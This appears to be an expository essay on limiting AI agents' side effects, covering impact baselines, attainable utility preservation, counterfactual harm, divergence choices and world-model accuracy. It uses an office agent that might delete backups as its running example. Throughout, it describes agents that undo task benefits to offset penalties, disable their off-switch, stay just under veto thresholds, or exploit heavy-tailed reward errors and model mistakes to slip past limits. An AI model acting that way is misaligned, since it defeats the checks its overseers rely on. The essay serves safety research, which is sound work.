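This is a more serious problem for a goal than for a limit. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that the framing assumes an interest in getting an AI to learn human values. An AI that maximises a flawed list may push whatever the list gets wrong to an extreme. A limit only has to detect when something has gone badly wrong, and a rough stand-in may be good enough for that. Armstrong and Levinstein argue this about their own list. They say nobody has to measure the variables or define them exactly, and the Shanghai closing numbers could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. To get past the limit, a harmful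 plan would have to leave all the variables roughly unchanged, and they expect such plans to become rapidly harder to find as the list grows.

The reply works best for sweeping changes. An AI that took over a region's power supply would disturb thousands of ordinary things, and a wide list would probably include some of them. But deleting 30 backups doesn't change the air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai, and it wouldn't show up in a billion variables of that kind. For harms of this size, the firm needs a short list of the things it must not lose, whether or not it also uses a wide one.

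The wide list has a limit even against sweeping changes. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and then set every variable to any value, so the list has to stop the AI before it gains that control. Six years later, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

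### How far ahead to look

A short horizon misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step and breaks only when it reaches the end. A long horizon includes the breakage, but it also includes more disturbances unrelated to the plan, and predictions become less accurate further into the future.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* counts all future steps and discounts later ones by a factor $\gamma$, as an occupancy measure does. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use a simpler method, comparing the two courses of events at one fixed later step, which misses whatever happens after it. In their small simulated worlds, the results did not depend on how far ahead they looked, as long as the relevant events fell within that range.

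Forecasting an action's consequences also requires an assumption about what the agent will do next. Turner and colleagues assume that it does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* objects that, under this assumption, an agent about to jump can't take its landing into account. Similarly, the office agent might plan to stop the database for three hours while it moves files. If the forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after stopping the database, the plan appears to cause a week-long outage of 168 hours. Forecasting with the agent's own policy avoids this error, but the forecast may then include a restart that the agent never carries out.

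A firm can check its choice of horizon by forecasting to several dates and looking for a sudden change in the score. For example, deleting the backups scores 30 points on Tuesday and 0 on Friday when compared with doing nothing. Something else must therefore happen to the backups between those days, and the firm should investigate it.

### Four baselines

The jump also depends on the baseline. The next table scores the three plans against different baselines, counting staff files instead of all files.

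| Baseline | Delete backups | Clear temporary files | Move files to cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's state | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| Doing nothing, one day ahead | 30 | 2 | 18 |
| Doing nothing, one week ahead | 0 | 32 | 48 |
| The same, counting only changes for the worse | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Tested agent, which clears temporary files | 32 | 0 | 16 |

The *starting state* is the simplest baseline, because nobody has to predict what would have happened without the agent. But it attributes to the agent everything that changes by itself, such as the moving hands of a clock. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a simulated restaurant where a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. Agents without a penalty mostly left it alone. With the starting state as baseline,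 two of the three penalties tested made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In the office, limiting changes in the log's size from this baseline would also give the agent a reason to switch logging off.

*Inaction from the start* compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the benefit of its own task. In another test from the same paper, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under most of the penalties tested with this baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back.

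The office agent could do the same. Suppose it clears the temporary files on Monday, and the firm scores the job as finished. From Thursday on, the baseline world has no backups and the real world has 30. The agent is therefore penalized 30 points a day for having saved the backups, and it could end the penalty by deleting them.

*Inaction from the present step* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent incurs a penalty for each effect once, when it causes the effect, so undoing it later gains nothing. In the experiments this removed both the interference and the offsetting, but it also removes the incentive to undo things the agent ought to undo. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* gives the example of an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.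 The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty.

This baseline also shifts to include the damage already done, so a cap on each action has the same weakness as a per-step limit on action probabilities. Under a cap of 2 points per action, the agent could delete all 30 backups one at a time, though a penalty summed over all its actions would still reach 30 points. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar worry that a series of separate AIs could each have a low impact but together have a large one.

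Neither inaction baseline penalizes harm that inaction would also have allowed. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. The week-ahead forecast in the table has the same fault. The emergency rule would have deleted the backups, so deleting them scores 0, while the two plans that save them score 30 points more than before. Counting only changes for the worse removes those extra points, but the deletion still ranks first.

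For the car, the relative-reachability paper suggests a baseline that follows the road, though it says that such policies are hard to define for tasks in general. The *reference policy* is a ready-made baseline that the firm has already tested, and it keeps the car on the road, or the office running, without anyone having to design a safe default. In the table it ranks the plans sensibly. But with this baseline, whatever the reference policy does is not penalized. If the tested agent habitually deleted backups, deleting them would score 0 again. Improvements on the tested agent also count as departures. Doing nothing is a better baseline for an optional job whose effects would not happen without the agent, and the reference policy is better where the system has to keep something running.

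### Measuring lost options instead of changed states

Moving files to the cloud changes thousands of file locations, but the firm can move them all back. Some researchers therefore measure what a change makes impossible. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

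where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state $s'$:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It reached its maximum after any irreversible step, so breaking one vase counted the same as breaking a hundred. In a test of the two measures, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either right or down. Neither push was fully reversible, but pushing right left the box free to move, while pushing down wedged it permanently in a corner. With the older measure, the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box, but with relative reachability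 it took the longer route and left the box free to move.

Relative reachability still depends on how the designer describes the states. Suppose a state is simply the set of files that exist, deleted files never come back, and there is no discounting. Deleting one file makes every state that contains it unreachable, which is half of all states. Deleting $k$ files makes a share $1-2^{-k}$ of them unreachable. This share is practically 1 for both 30 backups and 40,000 temporary files, so the measure doesn't distinguish the harmful plan from the harmless one. The paper suggests giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned from their feedback, but this brings back the problem of choosing variables. The paper also says that the exact calculation, which compares every pair of states, is feasible only in very small simulated worlds.

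Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their *attainable utility preservation* uses a set of auxiliary goals besides the agent's task. For goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best discounted score that the agent could still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

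where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the office agent, one auxiliary goal might be to restore last March's accounts and another to open any staff file quickly. Deleting the backups makes the first goal impossible, while clearing the temporary files affects neither.

The goals need not be well chosen. Turner and colleagues drew 30 goals at random in each of five small grid worlds, each testing for a different failure, including a wedged crate, a collision with a person and offsetting. The full version of their method, which had a perfect model of each world, avoided all five failures. In the crate world, five random goals were enough. They conclude that the ability to pursue one goal correlates with the ability to pursue many others, so protecting some arbitrary goals tends to protect the right one. When they changed the baseline to inaction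 from the start, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. When they changed it to the starting state, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that will soon be shut down can pursue its auxiliary goals for longer if it disables the off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. In the experiments, the versions that counted only losses did disable the switch. But penalising gains also makes the agent less able to make changes that people want, as the relative-reachability paper notes.

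The penalty also depends on how long the forecast has the agent do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary goal of staying switched on is worth 250 if the agent disables the off-switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. If the forecast instead has the agent do nothing until it is shut down, the penalty is about 250.

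Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve, which may differ from what people could still achieve. If the backups are encrypted and only the accountant has the key, the agent could never have restored anything from them, so deleting them doesn't reduce what it can achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the formula to language-model agents by replacing the attainable scores with any ratings that overseers give to an action and to a designated cautious alternative.

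### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Even with a perfect list of variables, a limit that compares only the distributions of outcomes can miss harm to individuals. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. With both treatments, 80% of patients survive, so every divergence between outcome distributions gives them the same value. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second would have survived without it.

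They define harm by comparing each actual outcome $y$ with the outcomes $y^*$ that the same person would have had under a default action. With $U$ for the value of an outcome to that person, the harm of action $a$ is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(y^* \text{ under the default} \mid a, y\big)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}.$$

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Calculating this harm requires a causal model, because no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so outcome statistics alone do not determine it. Richens and colleagues applied the definition to a dose model for the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

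The definition still needs a default, and Richens and colleagues base it on what a person owes. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has failed to benefit him. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him, because the default is that she hands them over. By the same reasoning, if looking after the backups is part of the office agent's job, the firm should compare the outcome with one in which the backups survive.

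Richens and colleagues also deal with harm that would have happened anyway. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had done nothing. They then compute only the direct harm, by holding Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs. The firm's emergency rule is like Eve, because it would have deleted the backups if the agent had not. If the agent deletes them on Monday, the disk never fills and the rule never runs. If the rule is held fixed as not running, the firm would have had 30 backups without the agent's deletion, so the plan scores 30 again.

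But no single measure of harm gives the answer people want in every case. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents another thief from taking $2, seems to have harmed him. Someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture arguably hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal structure, and they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. The firm would have to choose between these measures if its agent deleted ten backups to stop the rule from deleting all 30. The total effect would be 20 backups saved, while the direct harm would be ten lost.

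### Exempting the intended effect

A limit that covers every consequence also covers the one the firm wants. If the limit is a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh it. The relative-reachability paper gives the example that making an omelette is worth breaking eggs, but saving a few steps is not worth breaking a vase. A hard limit doesn't allow this trade-off, so it would forbid making the omelette however large the reward.

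The disk example instead leaves free space out of the score, which is safe only up to the amount the firm asked for. If the exemption has no upper bound, a plan that wipes half the disk adds nothing to its score for the extra space it frees, and the firm must rely entirely on the other variables to rule it out. The firm could exempt the first 300 GB and count anything beyond that.

Success also has consequences. The rescued vase stays intact, and the freed space might let a delayed data import run. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* proposes drawing a causal graph and exempting everything that follows from reaching the goal from the limit. The agent could then close the front door behind it, but would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt. The proposal requires a task with a definite end state, and the paper leaves open how to extend it to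 tasks that give reward continuously. It also exempts the bad consequences of success along with the good ones, so if the delayed import overwrote this year's accounts, the limit would not count the loss.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a stock is picked at random if the AI is off. They would compare the worlds in which the AI's pick outperforms all the others with the worlds in which the random pick does. The AI can make that success more likely, but its other effects on the world must match those of a lucky random pick.

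This works if success without the AI is reasonably likely and happens harmlessly. In the disk example, success without the AI is almost certain, but only because the emergency rule deletes the backups. The comparison world therefore has 300 GB of new space and no backups, so the AI's deletion of the backups still scores 0. The firm would have to compare only with worlds in which the space became free and the backups survived, which requires already having the backups on its list.

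## Choosing the distance and setting the limit

Once the backups are on its list, the firm still needs a number for how far apart two forecasts are. The worst harms are usually unlikely, so this number has to be sensitive to a small probability of a large loss. KL divergence, the usual choice, is barely sensitive to it. The firm also has to decide what happens when the number is too high. It could lower the agent's score, count the distance against an allowance that can run out, or use a check to block the action.

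### One rare disaster under four measures

Suppose a disaster would destroy all 20,000 customer records. Its probability is one in a million under the baseline and one in a thousand under the new policy, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence between the two outcome distributions is

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0069 - 0.0010 = 0.0059 \text{ nats}.$$

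The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\frac{0.001^2}{0.000001} + \frac{0.999^2}{0.999999} - 1 \approx 0.998.$$

A quantilizer limits the largest probability ratio, which is 1,000 here. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in records lost, a probability of 0.000999 must move a distance of 20,000 records, so the Wasserstein distance is about 20 records. For a loss of $L$, the Wasserstein distance is about $0.001L$.

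| Measure | Value | If the disaster destroyed one record | If the baseline probability were one in ten million | What the firm must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0059 nats | 0.0059 nats | 0.0082 nats | Both probabilities |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | Both probabilities, the baseline's accurately |
| Largest ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | The same, for every possible outcome |
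| Wasserstein distance | 20 records | 0.001 records | 20 records | The new probability and the size of the loss |

The first three measures use only probabilities, so they give a lost database and a lost record the same value. Recording the outcome as "20,000 records lost" instead of "disaster" doesn't help, because these measures treat the number as a label. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, explain, all three belong to one family, the *Rényi divergences*:

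$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,R) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\,R(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

KL is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order $\alpha$ approaches 1. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The disaster measures 0.006 nats under KL, 0.69 at order 2 and 6.9 at infinite order, so higher orders are more sensitive to rare outcomes that have become more common.

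A higher order also requires a better estimate of the baseline. The firm would have to watch about three million runs without a disaster to be 95% sure that the baseline's probability of disaster is below one in a million. If it estimated that probability by counting disasters in a smaller sample and found none, the estimate would be zero and all three divergences would be infinite, while the Wasserstein distance would still be 20 records.

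That distance also has a weakness. A policy that always loses 20 records and a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster are both 20 records from a baseline that loses none, though the firm could survive losing 20 records and might not survive the disaster. If the firm squares each loss before taking differences, the certain loss counts as 400 and the one-in-a-thousand disaster as 400,000.

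If the firm knows the standard deviation of losses under the baseline, it can also use chi-squared to bound the change in expected loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most that standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared. In the example, the standard deviation is 20 records and chi-squared is about 1, so the bound is again 20 records.

### Unlimited score at almost no KL

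KL divergence responds weakly to rare outcomes, which also matters for the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed*, a policy can make it arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

Suppose a reward model's score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. A new policy replies as before, except that scores above 1,000 occur once in 100 replies instead of once in a billion. The average score rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. The policy could instead make scores above a million occur once in 100,000 replies. The average again rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

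In general, the policy raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{score} > t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression approaches zero as $t$ rises. If the tail were $e^{-t}$, the logarithm would equal $t$, and raising the average by 10 would take about 10 nats at any high threshold.

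The extra score may bring no true benefit. Kwa and colleagues model the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy with a vanishing KL divergence cannot raise the true value noticeably, so nearly all of its gain is error. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find one.

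To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only small gains in score at a large KL divergence. But the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

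Light-tailed error is not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is both light-tailed and independent of the true value. Yet other researchers have seen true value fall as training raises the scores of ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because the errors depend on the true value.

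Zhang and colleagues have since shown that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in score finite for tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with any positive $\theta$. The reason is that the best policy under a KL limit multiplies a reply's probability by an exponential of its score, while under a chi-squared limit the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold.

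A tail of $1/t^3$ is too heavy for the theorem, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers it because the variance is finite. From the first shift in the example to the second, the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million while the KL divergence falls. A chi-squared limit of 1 would keep the average gain to at most 0.87.

The evidence from training is more modest. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models still look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they stretched the scores and, in a separate test, attacked reward models with special token strings. In both tests, scores inflated less with higher-order penalties than with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on an unmodified reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy,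 and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties' medians is smaller than the spread between KL runs.

A KL limit on outcomes would not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues say that the weakness extends to KL divergence between the states that policies visit. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between outcomes is never larger than the divergence between trajectories, so any policy in their theorem would satisfy the outcome limit at least as easily.

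The same theorem applies to losses. If the loss has a maximum, as with 20,000 records, a small enough KL divergence keeps the expected loss small. But financial losses are often heavy-tailed, and then a policy can raise the expected loss without limit with almost no KL divergence. A Wasserstein limit that measures distance by the difference in loss rules this out, because the expected loss cannot rise by more than the Wasserstein distance.

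### Wasserstein penalties in language-model training

Some researchers have already replaced KL with a Wasserstein distance in training language models. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a model that answers "cat" when asked what is in a picture. One new version answers "kitten" and another "table". Measures that compare only the probabilities of each word cannot tell that "kitten" is the smaller change. Na and colleagues therefore use the distance between tokens in the model's *embedding space*, where tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar lists of numbers:

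$$W(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{P}\;\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the distance between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved between them. The plan $P$ must turn one policy's next-token distribution into the other's. Solving for $P$ exactly is too slow for a whole vocabulary, so the method approximates the solution and keeps only the most likely tokens. This adds 2.5% to the training time per step.

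When Na and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with the penalty, GPT-4 preferred its outputs to those from KL training in 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries was 53%. Each test used 50 prompts, sampled five times. GPT-4 preferred outputs from chi-squared training to those from KL training in 54% of comparisons on summaries but only 34% on dialogue. Na and colleagues still had to find the penalty's coefficient by trial and error, though training was stable over a wider range of coefficients than with the other measures.

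This penalty works better for the rewritten email than for the database. "Hi" and "Dear" may well be close in embedding space, but "y" and "n" may be too, and neither distance depends on what the clean-up script does next. *OTROPE* (2026), which evaluates a model instead of training it, compares embeddings of whole prompts and replies and has the same limitation. To measure consequences, the firm would have to replace the tokens in the formula with forecast outcomes and define $C_{ij}$ by the difference in loss. The mathematics would stay the same, but the firm would need a forecast and a value for each loss.

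### Cures and poisonings

A distance measures how much an outcome changes, whether for better or worse. If a firm has given up on 2,000 lost records, an agent that recovers them is as far from the baseline as one that deletes 2,000 others.

A one-sided measure counts only changes for the worse. The simplest version takes the expected loss of each kind, such as records, money or hours of outage, and adds up the increases:

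$$H = \sum_i w_i\,\max\!\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}_b[\ell_i]\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of kind $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is the baseline. If each record has a weight of 1, recovering the records now scores 0 and deleting them scores 2,000. An agent that recovers 2,000 records for one client and deletes 2,000 belonging to another would also score 0, unless the firm counts each client's records separately.

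Someone has to decide which direction is bad for each variable, and how bad. The answer is obvious for lost records but not for the number of running programs or the agent's access rights. If the firm counts only deletions as harm, an agent that sends customers 100,000 unwanted emails scores 0. In Turner and colleagues' grid-world experiments, agents disabled their off-switch when the penalty covered only losses of ability. A sensible compromise is to use a one-sided measure where the bad direction is clear and a two-sided one for variables such as access rights, where any large change is worth checking.

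A developer can also build caution into the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar replies. Policies trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, though the penalty helped a great deal with the original model. Fine-tuning corrects overestimates of a reply's quality, but the firm would still have to include the backups in what the score measures.

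### Penalty, budget or veto

A penalty subtracts $\lambda D$ from the proxy reward, so an agent will still choose a behaviour with a large $D$ if the extra reward is large enough. Under a KL penalty, the odds of an output rise exponentially with its extra reward, as they did at the deletion prompt. *GARDO* (2025) applies the same formula to image generators. With a coefficient of 0.1, an extra reward of 1 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 2%, and an extra reward of 2 raises it to 99.8%.

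*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) explains that reward minus penalty is a guaranteed minimum for the policy's reward if an adversary changes the reward function within a certain set. An agent that always answers y incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the reference probability of y. With $\beta = 0.1$, this allows for an overestimate of y's reward by 0.39 if the tested agent answers y 2% of the time, and by 1.4 if it does so once in a million times, regardless of the size of the database.

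If the penalty is on expected loss, the firm can derive the coefficient, which is the penalty per record, from the harm it wants to deter. Suppose a finished job earns a reward of 1, and the firm won't accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all 20,000 of its records for one job. The expected loss is 20 records, so the coefficient must exceed 0.05. The firm can then test the coefficient by replaying jobs that its staff approved. If an approved job has an expected loss of two records, the penalty is about 0.1, and the agent will still do the job. If safe jobs have a predicted loss of 30 records, the penalty would exceed the reward and stop them, so the firm needs a better forecast or a different form of limit. No fixed coefficient works if the proxy reward has no maximum. For a penalty on states visited, Laidlaw and colleagues derive the coefficient from how well the proxy tracks the true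 reward.

A budget sets a maximum for $D$, whatever the reward. The firm could forecast the excess loss of 1,000 approved jobs and set the budget so that 990 pass and a person reviews the other ten. But an agent under a budget gains nothing by leaving any of it unused. Kwa and colleagues think that a cap on KL probably leaves the true value near the base policy's if the error is heavy-tailed. In their toy model, a policy can raise its score without using more KL by making its faulty replies score even higher. To compensate, it either produces fewer of them or lets its ordinary replies get worse. Once the score is already large, letting the ordinary replies get worse raises it much more. They expect the same if developers keep adjusting the coefficient to hold KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

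The firm can replay safe jobs to learn how often the limit will interrupt good work, but not how often the limit will miss harm. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a version of this for language models that judge other models' outputs. Suppose such a judge overrates 100 different bad outputs, which together make up one in a thousand of the base model's outputs. If experts label 71,000 of the base model's outputs and correct the judge on those, there is at least a 95% chance that about a dozen or more of the bad outputs remain uncorrected. Strongly optimising the model for the judge's ratings then concentrates its outputs on the uncorrected ones.

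Their remedy is to draw the examples from an *envelope*, which weights each output by the highest probability it could reach after training on any plausible correction of the judge. In the same example, about 1,500 labels would be enough to find all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. This assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually cannot verify that. The firm should therefore test its limit on approved jobs and also on plans that a more heavily optimised agent might choose, such as deletions on a copy of the server.

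A veto blocks an action if a forecast crosses a threshold, however large the reward. The firm might block any action with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying over 1,000 records. The probability of the example's disaster is above that limit under the new policy but not under the baseline. The firm can set the loss threshold at a loss it could not recover from, then use the approved jobs to check how often the veto stops safe work. The firm would need about 30,000 trials without such a loss to be 95% sure that a kind of action is below the probability threshold.

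An agent can also avoid a veto by staying just under its threshold, for instance by deleting 999 records at a time. A veto therefore suits losses the firm could not survive, and a budget is better for smaller losses that add up.

### Adding up over actions, copies and versions

Suppose the firm runs 50 copies of the agent, and each takes 20 actions a day with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per action. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% on the first day, although each action has a KL divergence from the baseline of only 0.006 nats. Even at the baseline's rate of one in a million, the chance is 22% over 250 working days. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the firm would have to limit the average chance per action to one in 25 million.

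The copies can share one loss budget and subtract each action's forecast loss from it. This wastes less than giving every action an equal allowance, since most actions risk nothing. When the budget runs out, the agents have to ask a person. If the losses are separate, their expected values add up even when the actions are not independent. But a low expected loss can still include a small chance of a very large one. If each copy looks after a different client's database, one shared mistake could destroy all 50 at once, so the firm also needs a veto on the combined loss.

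Adding up the losses predicted for separate actions can miss a loss that the actions cause together. Suppose two copies of the agent each delete one of the last two backups. Each copy predicts no serious loss because it assumes that the other backup will survive, so the sum is zero. To catch this loss, the shared account would have to record the pending deletions as well as the predicted losses, and forecast the deletions' joint effect.

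Updates can use up a budget in the same way. If the firm makes each approved version the reference for the next, ten updates that each stay within 20 records of the previous version can end up 200 records from the version it first tested. The Wasserstein distance guarantees that the total is no larger than this. KL gives no such guarantee because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it is not a true distance.

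Ackermann and colleagues calculate that training in $k$ stages, with a new reference at each stage, should lead to the same policy as a single stage with a KL penalty $1/k$ times as strong. But in their experiments, the true reward was higher with resets. The firm can reset the reference for the training penalty and still measure its overall budget from the first version it tested.

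## How accurate the world model has to be

A world model is accurate enough if its errors are small compared with the limit it is used to enforce. The required accuracy rises with the number of steps in the forecast, because errors add up. It also rises with the number of plans the agent tries, because a search for plans with a low predicted impact tends to find those whose impact the model underestimates.

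### The error budget

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $e$ of the real one in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they give any event differ by at most $e$. One can then sample a predicted and a real trajectory together so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree on the next state with probability at least $1-e$. They agree on all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, so the predicted probability of any outcome is off by at most $1-(1-e)^H$, which is at most $He$.

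A limit on consequences compares two forecasts, one for the policy $\pi$ and one for the baseline $b$, and each can be off by $He$. If the distance $D$ is also total variation, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big|\,D\big(P_W(O\mid\pi),P_W(O\mid b)\big) - D\big(P(O\mid\pi),P(O\mid b)\big)\Big| \;\le\; 2He,$$

where $P_W$ stands for the model's forecast and $P$ for reality. With $e = 0.01$ and 5 steps, the measured distance is within 0.1 of the true one. Over 50 steps the bound is 1.0, and since total variation never exceeds 1, the measurement may then contain no information at all. Using $(1-e)^H$ instead of its approximation brings the bound down only to 0.79.

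The world model has to be even more accurate when losses are rare and large. A predicted expected loss can be off by as much as the largest possible loss times the error in total variation. With 20,000 customer records at stake and $e = 0.01$, the predicted difference in expected loss over 5 steps could be off by 2,000 records. To predict this difference to within 20 records, the firm would need an $e$ of 0.0001 over 5 steps, or 0.00001 over 50.

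Testing can't easily establish such a figure. As with the veto's threshold, confirming an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, even for commands with only one possible result, and the finding would hold only for commands like those tested. The bound also depends on the largest error for any state and action, not the average. A model that predicts 99% of commands perfectly and gets the other 1% completely wrong has an average error of 0.01, but if an agent uses only commands from that 1%, the error is 1 at every step.

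### Errors that cancel

The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that both forecasts are wrong by the full amount and in opposite directions. Suppose the model predicts that the server's log grows by 5 GB a day when it grows by 7 GB. After a week, both forecasts are 14 GB too low, but the difference between them is correct.

If each forecast of a quantity has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the difference has standard deviation

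$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If the error in each forecast has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the difference between the two forecasts has standard deviation $1.4\sigma$ when the errors are independent and $0.45\sigma$ when their correlation is 0.9. Running both forecasts from the same starting state and with the same random events, such as the same emails arriving at the same times, can raise the correlation.

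Errors about the action's own effects don't cancel. If the model represents a script that deletes the database as a harmless clean-up, it predicts no loss whether the agent answers n or y, which is wrong only for y. The baseline forecast therefore has no matching error. An error about the surroundings may not cancel either if the action determines whether it matters. A model that omits the emergency rule predicts that all 30 backups survive whether the agent clears temporary files or does nothing. The predicted difference is zero, but the true difference is 30 backups, because the rule runs only if the disk fills up.

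### Searching for harmless plans finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, each with a true impact of 10, and the limit is 5. The model's forecast is the true impact plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Each plan has a 0.6% chance of passing, since the model would have to underestimate its impact by at least 5, or 2.5 standard deviations.

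If the firm tested the limit on single plans, it would find that the limit blocks 99.4% of harmful ones. But if the agent tries all 1,000, about six will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%. The lowest predicted impact among them will be about 3.5.

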